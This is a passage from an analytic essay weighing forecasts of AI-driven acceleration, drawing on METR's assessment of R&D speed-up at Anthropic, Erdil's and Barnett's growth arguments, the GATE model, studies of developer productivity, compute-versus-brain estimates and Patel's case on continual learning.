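METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 adds about 0.7, which roughly matches the 1.7-fold speed-up in the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating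 further over the next year.

Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR's access to this evidence is some reason to trust its conclusion more than the public data alone would justify, but it doesn't make the 80% precise. The public evidence also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and it is hard to use such tasks to test the judgement that Schulman found lacking.

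### Better researchers or more experiments

METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. The bottleneck argument is mostly about the chips used to run experiments, and Anthropic may have added many of those.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thought the company's experimental compute had probably grown too. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong incentive to expand experimental compute to match. Tadepalli used a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves AI directly responsible for about 44% of the acceleration.

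Tadepalli inferred the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the true share depends on how many chips the company moved to experiments. It would have had to buy those chips or take them from training and paying customers, which could have kept the increase small. But even a modest increase would mean that METR measured AI research speeding itself up with additional chips.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much AI helps each researcher. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, inferred this from the doubling of progress. AI improves through both software and training compute, so if training compute stays on its old trend, software must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a range of two to three times. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two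 matter equally and experimental compute is also on its old trend, labour must have risen by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to around ten times because faster research uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve times.

If experimental compute had instead grown as much as labour, an uplift of two to three would have been enough. METR's headline figure could therefore reflect either very productive AI researchers with an unchanged supply of chips or moderately productive ones with many more chips for experiments. The staff reports support the first explanation, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

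Even if Cotra is right about the tenfold uplift, it is weak evidence about the ceiling. In the table above, ten times the labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.7 and 3.2 times as fast with an elasticity of 1, both close to Cotra's range for software. Only an elasticity of around 0.5 looks too low to fit that range.

METR also measured faster progress over about a year, but a one-time gain from automating most coding could produce the same figure without each improvement making the next one come sooner. Cotra pointed out that such a gain would fade as ideas became harder to find, and AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold progress at the new pace. If Anthropic were still improving at twice the old rate in late 2027 with little extra compute for experiments, that would be much stronger evidence of this feedback loop.

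Companies could settle more of this by experiment. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much less the teams with fewer chips achieve. It also proposes separating the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms, and testing how innovations behave at different scales. The tests at different scales would provide direct evidence about Erdil's second premise. AI companies are the only organisations with enough chips and researchers to run most of these tests, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that they might not publish the results.

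### Erdil's odds

In April 2025 Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithms would improve at ten times their usual speed for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He wrote that his arguments were "not very strong", and that if they were wrong, a software-only singularity was about as likely as not. These estimates imply that he gave his arguments roughly an 80% chance of being right.

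The low end of Davidson's 10–40% range matches Erdil's estimate, but Davidson's range is for a bigger event. If software efficiency normally triples in a year, three months at ten times that pace would multiply it by about 16, whereas Davidson required a factor of 100,000. But Davidson set no deadline, so the estimates are not directly comparable.

Erdil's November 2026 estimate of 10–20% covered only the next three years. His original 10% covered a decade, so if he spread it evenly and meant the same event both times, the newer estimate implies three to seven times the risk per year. He still thought the event unlikely. Even if he is right, AI could keep speeding up research as long as companies kept adding chips, and he had always thought explosive growth plausible once AI had automated enough of the economy to produce chips much faster.

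## Growth through broad automation, and how slowly it might spread

Many economists doubt that AI will cause explosive growth, which usually means world output rising by more than 30% a year. Erdil thinks it is plausible, so he is closer to *AI 2027* than to most economists on how much AI will eventually change. He differs from *AI 2027* on the order of events, because he expects AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before growth accelerates. In his view, the acceleration would therefore come too late to make the automation of those jobs happen much sooner.

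In a conversation recorded in 2025, Erdil and Barnett estimated when the economy would see a milder acceleration, growing by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil also put AI that could do any remote job about 30 years away, ten years longer than he had estimated in his April 2025 essay, so he can't have held either figure very firmly. Barnett was only 70–80% sure that annual growth would exceed 30% even if AI matched people at everything and ran cheaply.

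### Ordinary work or research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett expected most of the value to come from AI doing the ordinary work that people already do, because most wages are paid for that work. The United States spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on labour for research and development (R&D). Erdil and Barnett were arguing against leaders of AI companies, who often describe the benefits of AI mainly as scientific discoveries.

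Erdil and Barnett also estimated how much R&D had contributed to growth. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year. About 0.8 percentage points of that came from total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. In official statistics, research funded by private firms accounts for 0.2 points, and Erdil and Barnett added another 0.2 for public research. Together, these make up about 20% of the growth. Roughly half of the growth came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment. Better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

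The 20% figure probably understates the importance of research. Companies buy new equipment partly because research has improved it, and in the standard growth model, capital per worker eventually stops rising if productivity does. If the rise in capital per worker is entirely a result of rising productivity, research accounts for 0.4 out of 0.8, or half.

Erdil and Barnett answered critics who think the statistics miss much of the benefit of research by citing a well-known study that attributes all productivity growth to research. Even that study implies that 1% more research spending raises output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour. But research employs so few people that a given number of AI workers would expand it by a much larger percentage. If AI workers are scarce at first, research could therefore be the best use of them for society. Companies might still use them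 for ordinary work, since most of the benefit of a discovery goes to others.

To show how hard research jobs are to automate, Erdil and Barnett examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The other eight required laboratory skills, coordination with colleagues or long projects. Erdil and Barnett concluded that AI would automate a large share of the general workforce before it could fully take over research. But medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which doesn't involve handling toxic chemicals or tissue samples.

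### How automation feeds on itself

The growth that Erdil and Barnett expected comes from a loop:

1. AI takes over some tasks, which raises output.
2. People reinvest part of the extra output in chips, data centres, factories and research.
3. The additional computing power lets them train more capable AI and run more copies of it.
4. AI takes over more tasks, and output rises again.

In today's economy, people can build more machines but can't build more workers. Each additional machine therefore adds less than the one before. If AI can do all the work, factories can in effect produce workers too, and doubling both machines and workers doubles output. The growth rate is then:

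growth = s · a − d

Here s is the share of output that people reinvest, a is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines and AI workers, and d is the share of this stock that wears out each year. Suppose people reinvest 40% of output and 10% of the stock wears out each year. If each dollar of stock produces 50 cents a year, the economy grows by 10% a year (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1). If better technology raises that output to a dollar, the economy grows by 30% a year.

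This loop involves building a lot of physical equipment and replacing many workers, unlike a software-only singularity. Epoch AI called this loop a "general automation explosion". Erdil and Barnett expected several disruptive waves of job losses before growth became explosive, and they thought the public would have plenty of warning.

### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) introduced a model of this loop that anyone can run online. Users choose assumptions such as how much computing power full automation would take and how quickly research improves chips and software.

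In the model, part of the world's output buys chips, and part pays for research into better chips and software. Together these determine effective compute, which counts better software as extra chips. Better software improves every existing chip, while better chip designs help only new ones. According to the technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), about 30% of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and costs rise steeply if the world expands the stock too quickly.

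Effective compute then has two uses. Some of it trains AI, and the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. The share of tasks that AI can automate, f, is:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

C is the effective compute behind the most capable AI, adjusted to allow for letting it work longer on each problem. The share stays at its starting level, f₀, until C reaches C₀, and becomes 100% when C reaches T. For example, if AI starts with 10% of tasks and T is a million times C₀, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of all tasks.

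The remaining compute runs "digital workers", which do the automated tasks while people do the others. In the model, the work of both is combined with physical capital and resources in fixed supply, such as land, to produce output. An imaginary planner then decides how to split this output between consumption and reinvestment to make a typical household as well off as possible over time.

The tasks are complements, so the ones that only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. The table shows how many times larger the economy's labour input could become at that elasticity with unlimited digital workers for every automated task.

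| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 350 | 35 |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Automating the first half of all tasks could raise the labour input almost sixfold, and automating the next 40% could raise it another 60-fold. This is why broad automation matters so much in Erdil's account, though the gains from partial automation are still very large by ordinary standards.

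### What its authors claim

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that growth passed 20% a year in their model's default run once AI could do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% required AI to do 50–70% of them. They then made the model more cautious by assuming that investors were unsure how much AI could automate, that AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and that displaced workers couldn't change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak.

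Potlogea and Ho did not treat these results as forecasts. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they called "extremely unlikely". The run also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They couldn't fully explain the difference. They concluded only that fast growth follows from a wide range of assumptions, so nobody should be confident that it is impossible or that it is certain.

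Even that conclusion depends on what the model includes. In the model, the planner knows how valuable automation will be, and enough compute eventually automates every task. The model leaves out shortages of training data, competition between companies and the robots that physical work would require. It also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster. It doesn't allow for the usual kind of software-only singularity, because in the model software could improve that quickly only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year.

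The economists Jones and Tonetti also modeled tasks as complements but got a very different result. They calibrated their model to the history of automation and found that growth accelerates, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would otherwise have been. Much of the difference probably comes from how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks. In GATE, that pace depends on computing power, which has been growing very fast, whereas Jones and Tonetti base it on past automation, which spread over generations. Neither approach is based on direct evidence about how much compute it takes to automate an average job.

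The automated share in GATE is the share of tasks that AI can do, whether or not companies use it to do them, so the model can't help estimate how slowly AI will spread.

### Three causes of delay

AI that excels at difficult mathematics still does only a small part of the world's office work. There are three main explanations for this:

- Missing capability: AI can't yet do whole jobs to the standard that employers need.
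- Scarce complementary inputs: AI can do its part, but output also depends on other things, such as chips, factories or human judgement, that haven't increased to match.
- Slow adoption: AI can do the work and everything else is available, but organisations haven't yet changed how they operate.

Better AI would remove the first cause directly. Building more of the missing inputs would ease the second. The third depends on how quickly people and institutions change.

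Erdil relies mainly on the first two. In his conversation with Barnett, he said AI had improved far less at carrying out plans and adapting them to changing circumstances than at mathematics. He and Besiroglu illustrated complementary inputs with the Industrial Revolution in Patel's interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which they gave while launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. More horsepower was only one part of that revolution. Farming, transport, law and finance changed at the same time, and people moved to cities. Erdil and Besiroglu expected very smart AI to be similarly one of many changes.

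The best-known argument from slow adoption comes from outside this group. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that AI saw limited use outside programming because models lacked the abilities most jobs require. Some people instead pointed out that new technologies always spread slowly, which Patel called "cope", meaning an excuse for the models' shortcomings. He borrowed a comparison from Byrnes, who noted that skilled, experienced immigrants fit into a new economy almost immediately. An equally capable AI could do the same. In some ways it would be easier to take on than a person, since it could read a company's entire message history in minutes. Employers also take a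 risk with every new hire, but they could make any number of copies of an AI that had already proved itself.

Patel thought the main ability AI lacked was learning on the job, and he took AI companies' revenue as evidence of how much was missing. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he estimated that the companies' revenue was about 10,000 times smaller. Judging by the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the gap at the time was closer to 1,000 times, and by August 2026 it had shrunk to a few hundred times.

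Patel's argument is convincing for AI that can replace a person, because an employer could put it straight into an existing job. It is weaker for earlier AI. A system that can do 60% of a job doesn't fit any existing position, so a company has to divide the work differently and decide who checks the results. Slow adoption could therefore delay the effects of partial automation for years without delaying the effects of AGI much. The comparison with immigrants also doesn't address the need for complementary inputs, since a million brilliant newcomers would still need offices and equipment.

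### What happened to programmers

Programming is a good place to look for these causes, because AI is better at it than at most other work and programmers adopted it early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using such tools undetected. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

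| Measure of output | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attributed the difference to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. In the equal-weights formula for research and compute, the same elasticity would mean that even unlimited AI labour could raise output by only 26%.

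They also found a bottleneck among customers. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. Either the additional apps weren't very good or people had no more time to find and use them. Better AI would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

The study supports the argument from complementary inputs, but it also shows that this argument overlaps considerably with the one about missing capability, because human review is a bottleneck only as long as AI can't do it well enough. The study's adoption dates end in December 2025, and it leaves out software that companies build for their own use.

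*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied that kind of setting. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. Among the 802 developers studied, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat.

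AI may not account for the whole increase. In their main estimate, which removes changes common to the whole company, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold rise to AI, and stricter methods gave lower estimates. They also couldn't measure how useful the additional code was. But the pull requests had become larger and included more new features, so the engineers didn't reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

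The company dealt with the review bottleneck mainly by automating reviews. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A human step that looks essential in one year's data can therefore shrink quickly once a company has a reason to remove it. It is too early to know whether problems that human reviewers would have caught will appear later.

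Adoption took time even here. Output took ten months to nearly double, and gains grew as developers used AI more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Because everyone had access to the same models, this is some evidence against Patel, but the most productive developers may have chosen to use AI more. Ten months is also much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, but the company was unusually eager, and AI helped much less with its older code.

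The two studies differ on how much developers gain from better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the benefit to early users of Anthropic's coding tool rose sharply after the company released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. In the other study, He and colleagues detected no additional gain for AI users after that release or two others, but so few of the developers they studied were still working without AI that a real effect would have been hard to detect.

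### Why AI companies need not wait

People who expect short timelines reply that an AI company can use AI in its own research without first persuading a hospital or a bank to change how it works. The company's staff already know how to work with new models. They argue that if this speeds up AI research enough, slow adoption elsewhere will do little to delay AGI.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a year or two in which AI companies put their best people into improving the skills that speed up AI research. During that time, public models would be much worse at unrelated tasks than they could be. Teachers and novelists would see little change for a while, then a more abrupt change than researchers saw. On this view, slow growth in the wider economy is not evidence that AGI is far away.

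By late 2026, automation was so much further along in AI research at Anthropic than in ordinary office work that the order of events seemed to fit this reply better than Erdil and Barnett's forecast. Their claim about value could still be right, because most of the money could come from ordinary jobs even if AI research determines when AI becomes able to do them. An estimate of where the value lies is therefore not enough to predict when that will happen.

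But research has its own bottlenecks. Progress at Anthropic sped up far less than its staff thought their own productivity had, a gap like the one between writing code and releasing software.

AI companies also depend on the wider economy for money and chips. They can use their models internally without waiting for customers, but they need money from customers or investors to keep building larger data centres. If adoption is slow enough to disappoint investors, AI research will have to continue with fewer new chips.

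## Moravec's paradox and the computing power needed to replace workers

Another reason Erdil expected a long wait was that there might be too few chips to run all the AI workers, even if investors kept paying for chips and employers were eager to use AI. Once computers can do a task at all, they have usually done it far faster and more cheaply than people, and many forecasters with short timelines assume the same of AI workers. Erdil expected the first AI able to do all remote work to be no better than a human brain at turning computing power into economic value, and not much faster than a person.

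He argued that computers' speed advantage over people had been shrinking. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, is less than 10 times faster. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before each answer or action, which uses a lot of computing power.

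### Why easy tasks can be hard to automate

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as moving and perceiving, are often the hardest for machines. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

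Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had far longer to improve vision and movement than algebra. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, added that evolution improves a skill only if being better at it helps an animal leave more descendants. Basic communication is old, for example, but an animal gains little from being good at it if the rest of its species is bad at it. This would help explain why computers exchange information far faster than people do.

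The human genome is much too small to store what an adult brain knows. Erdil put the genome at about 400 megabytes and the brain's 100 trillion connections at around 100 terabytes. Evolution must therefore have improved the brain's structure and learning methods. Erdil concluded that the brain still has much better methods than AI for old and valuable skills, and that AI has to compensate with more data.

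People underestimate these skills because nearly everyone has them. As a rough test, Erdil suggested comparing the best performers with the average person after equal practice. The wider the gap, the sooner AI should automate the task. The gap is much smaller for using a fork than for chess, where programs needed about 100,000 times as much computing power to go from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion, counting better software as extra computing power.

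On this basis, Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate abstract mathematics, software engineering and digital art before the work of plumbers, mechanics or surgeons. That order has held up well. But he also expected the abstract parts of AI research to be automated early, which is hard to reconcile with his argument four months later that AI research would be about as hard to automate as remote work in general.

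Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he thinks it reflects the values of AI technologists more than the facts. Researchers' choice of which tasks to study and report on could explain much of the pattern, since they have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and little success to report on tasks that are hard for both. This possibility is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law, but it matters less for Erdil's prediction about which jobs AI will automate first, because he based the prediction on evolution and the supply of training data.

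### One chip per brain

To estimate a date, Erdil compared the world's AI chips with its brains. He assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 simple calculations, or operations, per second. One H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, can do about as many. (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists nearly twice that speed, but for less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Erdil used 16-bit.) For 8 billion people, the total is:

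8 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^24 operations per second

At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10^21, which is 2,000 times less.

Erdil then estimated what the world could afford in 20 years. If chips kept improving at their recent rate, a dollar would buy about 3 × 10^20 operations by 2045. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so spending $10 trillion a year would buy:

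(3 × 10^20 × 10^13) / (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 10^26 operations per second

That is about 12 times the total for all human brains. Erdil thought it was reasonable to expect AI's work to become more economically important than people's at that point.

Erdil's date includes a large margin. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. At that rate, $10 trillion a year would buy computing power equivalent to all human brains combined by about 2036, nine years before his date.

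The gap has also narrowed quickly. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, which reduces the gap from 2,000-fold to 400-fold. Part of the drop comes from counting other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. If that rate held throughout 2026, the gap is now about 150-fold.

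The table shows when computing power would match all human brains under two assumptions. In the middle column, the world spends $10 trillion a year and chips improve at the rate above. In the last column, the stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

| Operations per second needed | At $10 trillion a year | At 2.6-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^23 (a tenth of Erdil's figure) | 2028 | 2029 |
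| 8 × 10^24 (Erdil's figure) | 2036 | 2032 |
| 8 × 10^25 (ten times Erdil's figure) | 2044 | 2034 |

The top row applies if the brain does 10^14 operations per second or if AI is ten times as efficient as a brain. The bottom row applies if the brain does 10^16 operations per second or if AI is ten times less efficient. Epoch AI recounts that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used the 10^16 figure in 1999. Both brain estimates are within the range Erdil gave in 2024. A tenfold error in either assumption moves the date by eight years if only chip prices change, but by less than two and a half years if the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace.

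That growth depends mostly on spending, which would have to nearly double every year. By 2032, Nvidia alone would be selling about $16 trillion of chips a year, or roughly a seventh of today's world output. Epoch AI found that growth has already slowed once, with the computing power added each quarter growing about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The early dates in the last column are therefore possible only if AI first earns enormous sums, so Erdil's doubts about revenue apply here too.

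### Whether AI needs to match every brain

A bigger problem is that Erdil's calculation included everyone on Earth, although his argument was that AI would need at least as much computing power as the people who now do remote work. Suppose 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, do jobs that AI could do remotely. They work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while chips can run all week. Matching their working hours would take about 1.9 × 10^23 operations per second, roughly a fortieth of Erdil's total. At 2.6-fold yearly growth, the world's chips would reach that level in 2028. Companies also need chips for training and experiments. If they used only 44% of their chips to run models, as OpenAI did in 2025 by one estimate, reaching that level would take about a year longer.

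It is also unclear whether brains are the right unit. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's chips could replace on tasks its models could already do. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In software tests, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, so OpenAI could match the eight-hour workday of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch combined this range with an estimate based on how fast people think and got a median of 7 million workers. Dividing the same computing power by Erdil's brain estimate gives only about 100,000. Epoch described the two results as 500 times apart, but by its own figures the difference is 60 or 70 times.

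This suggests that AI can be much more efficient than a brain, but only on tasks it can already do. Erdil would expect this, since he thinks AI automates the tasks that suit it best first.

Long jobs do take much more computing power, as he predicted. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce at the end of 2025. They could produce 20 billion tokens per second when each request came with 8,000 tokens to read. With 128,000 tokens to read, which is closer to what an agent needs in a long project, they could produce only 500 million per second, one-fortieth as many.

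But costs also fall quickly once AI can do something. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, if the first AI able to do a job cost 100 times too much, it would become affordable in less than two years. Office work may not follow the same trend, but Li's figures suggest that agents are also getting cheaper to run. The world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than computing power did, though Epoch expects that pace to slow. Erdil was probably right that AI's advantage shrinks on harder tasks, but the resulting delay looks more like a few years than decades.

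### Revenue per chip

Erdil anticipated two objections. The first was that companies with a limited supply of AI workers would use them to replace the most productive people rather than average ones. The second was that a company can train a model once and run any number of copies, which it can't do with people. He accepted that both advantages would make AI more productive per chip in the long run, perhaps after it had automated most of the economy. But AI already had them, and they had not made it unusually productive. He estimated that the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, close to the world's average output per person. That figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, although models had become far more capable.

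AI revenue per chip still does not seem to have risen. If the chip stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it reached about 38 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, when the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, or about $5,000 a year per chip. The comparison is rough because many chips are used to train models or select advertisements rather than to run AI for paying customers. Erdil had said a decrease by 2030 would not surprise him.

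But earnings from AI that cannot do a whole job are a poor guide to earnings from AI that can. An H100 cost about $34,000 at launch. If AI running on ten of them could do a remote job at a person's pace, it could work around the clock and cover the hours of about four full-time employees, whose combined wages might be $200,000 a year. The chips would cost $340,000 and last for several years. Even with the added cost of electricity and buildings, AI could be ten times less efficient than a brain and still be a good investment. A shortage of chips would limit how many people AI could replace at first, without making it unprofitable to replace them.

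Revenue per chip could therefore jump when AI becomes able to do whole jobs. Erdil accepted part of this reasoning in March 2025. He agreed with Barnett's suggestion that AI might need several abilities together before its economic value rose sharply, so nobody could simply extrapolate from its past impact.

AI companies appear to be betting on such a jump. Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips coming into production through 2027 could run leading models for as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. Cheaper models could run for as many hours as 8 billion employees work. If a fifth of the computing power served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas recent revenue growth implies about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. They warned that supply could outrun demand.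 Their estimate counts hours worked and doesn't account for the quality of the work.

### The abilities Erdil thought were missing

Extra chips are of little use if AI cannot do the work. In their conversation, Erdil and Barnett discussed several abilities that models lacked:

- **Agency:** carrying out a plan and changing it when circumstances change. A Claude model took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, even though it had learned from many written guides to that game.
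- **Everyday reasoning:** in one puzzle, a model could pay $1 to open any of ten files, one of which contained a password worth $3. Finding the password takes about five tries on average, so the best choice is not to play. Models usually started opening files anyway.
- **Long context:** keeping track of a conversation or project over hours or days.
- **Multimodality:** working fluently with images and other material besides text.
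- **Unfamiliar situations:** when something unexpected happened in a game, models often decided that the game was broken.
- **Original concepts:** Erdil had never seen a model propose an interesting new mathematical definition.
- **Physical skill:** Barnett's example was assembling flat-pack furniture.

Barnett agreed with much of the list but was more optimistic. He said AI had mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning by the middle of the decade. If only three or four such areas remained, it might master them within 10 to 15 years. Erdil replied that the first three had taken a billionfold increase in computing power, and that only about another thousandfold increase was likely by 2030. He expected one more major ability by then, but probably not agency. He put the chance of AI matching the human brain by 2030 at about 15%.

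Barnett also pointed out that AI kept beating new tests soon after researchers created them, and he thought companies would solve problems like the file puzzle within a few years. Erdil thought each generation of models solved the old puzzles but failed at new ones that were no harder for people. Much of the disagreement was about transfer, or how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Language models had already shown more transfer than Barnett expected. Erdil thought a huge set of records of AI carrying out plans would probably be enough to fix AI's weakness at agency, but nobody had such records or knew what they would cost to produce.

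### The list in late 2026

Erdil had said he would change his mind if he saw rapid improvement on a test of agency that he trusted. He would be especially impressed if models became good at games for which they had no guide. That would matter more to him than even revenue growth.

ARC-AGI-3 is close to what he described. Its small, game-like environments come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz's model reviews, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3%. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

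This is strong evidence against Erdil's view that progress on unfamiliar situations would be slow. It is weaker evidence about whole jobs, because the environments are small and self-contained, whereas an employee may not discover a mistake until weeks later. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores also shows how much its performance depends on the software around it.

Agency has clearly improved outside games too, as AI's growing share of research work at Anthropic shows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was recently doubling about every month. Long context has become an engineering problem as well as a research problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, now tests hardware on long agent conversations, which strain a chip's memory. Models have also proved major theorems, though Erdil's complaint was about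 inventing concepts rather than finding proofs.

Robots appear to lag well behind. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) names "physical AI" (robots and other machines that act in the world) as one of the year's themes, but this is better evidence of investors' interest than of robots' skill. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but that one task took more than a decade of work. Assembling unfamiliar furniture takes finer touch and a wider range of movements than driving.

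Robots that are poor at physical work need not delay the full automation of remote work. They would be a bigger obstacle to the growth that Erdil expects afterwards, because people would still have to build the factories and data centres.

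## Whether AI must learn on the job

Patel considered learning on the job the most important ability that AI lacked, though it was not on Erdil's list of missing abilities. New employees are often of little use for their first few months, but as they learn the job over a few years they become hard to replace. In 2025 Patel argued that language models could not improve in this way, so AGI was further off than many of the researchers he interviewed expected. In November 2026 he still thought models lacked this ability, but he no longer thought this meant AGI was far off.

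### What counts as continual learning

Continual learning means gaining lasting skills from experience after training has ended. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), defined it as updating a model's weights from its use in deployment. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how a model responds to whatever it reads. Three common techniques resemble continual learning but fall short of this definition:

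- A long context window lets a model use everything it has read in the current session. The weights stay the same, so the next session starts from scratch.
- Stored notes carry some information from one session to the next as text. A model can read that a client dislikes phone calls, but it can't acquire a skill just by reading about it.
- Periodic retraining does change the weights, but the developer chooses the data and every user gets the same new model. As Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* points out, frequent releases can feel like continual learning without the model learning from its own failures.

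Some products do learn from use, in a narrow way. The coding tool Cursor trains its autocomplete model on more than 400 million requests a day, but only to predict which edits programmers will accept. The model needs that many requests because it learns so little from each update, and it doesn't learn how any particular company works.

A context window could in principle hold months of work, but this would take a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, Patel's example, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much as it keeps in its weights for each token of training text. At that rate, a six-month record of 10 million tokens would fill 3.2 terabytes for a single user, about 23 times the size of the model. Newer designs can compress this memory, so the limit may turn out to be mostly cost.

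### Patel's argument in 2025

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, made an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise.
2. Language models do not do this.
3. No available training method gives them the ability.
4. Models will therefore take over many tasks, but most jobs will stay with people.

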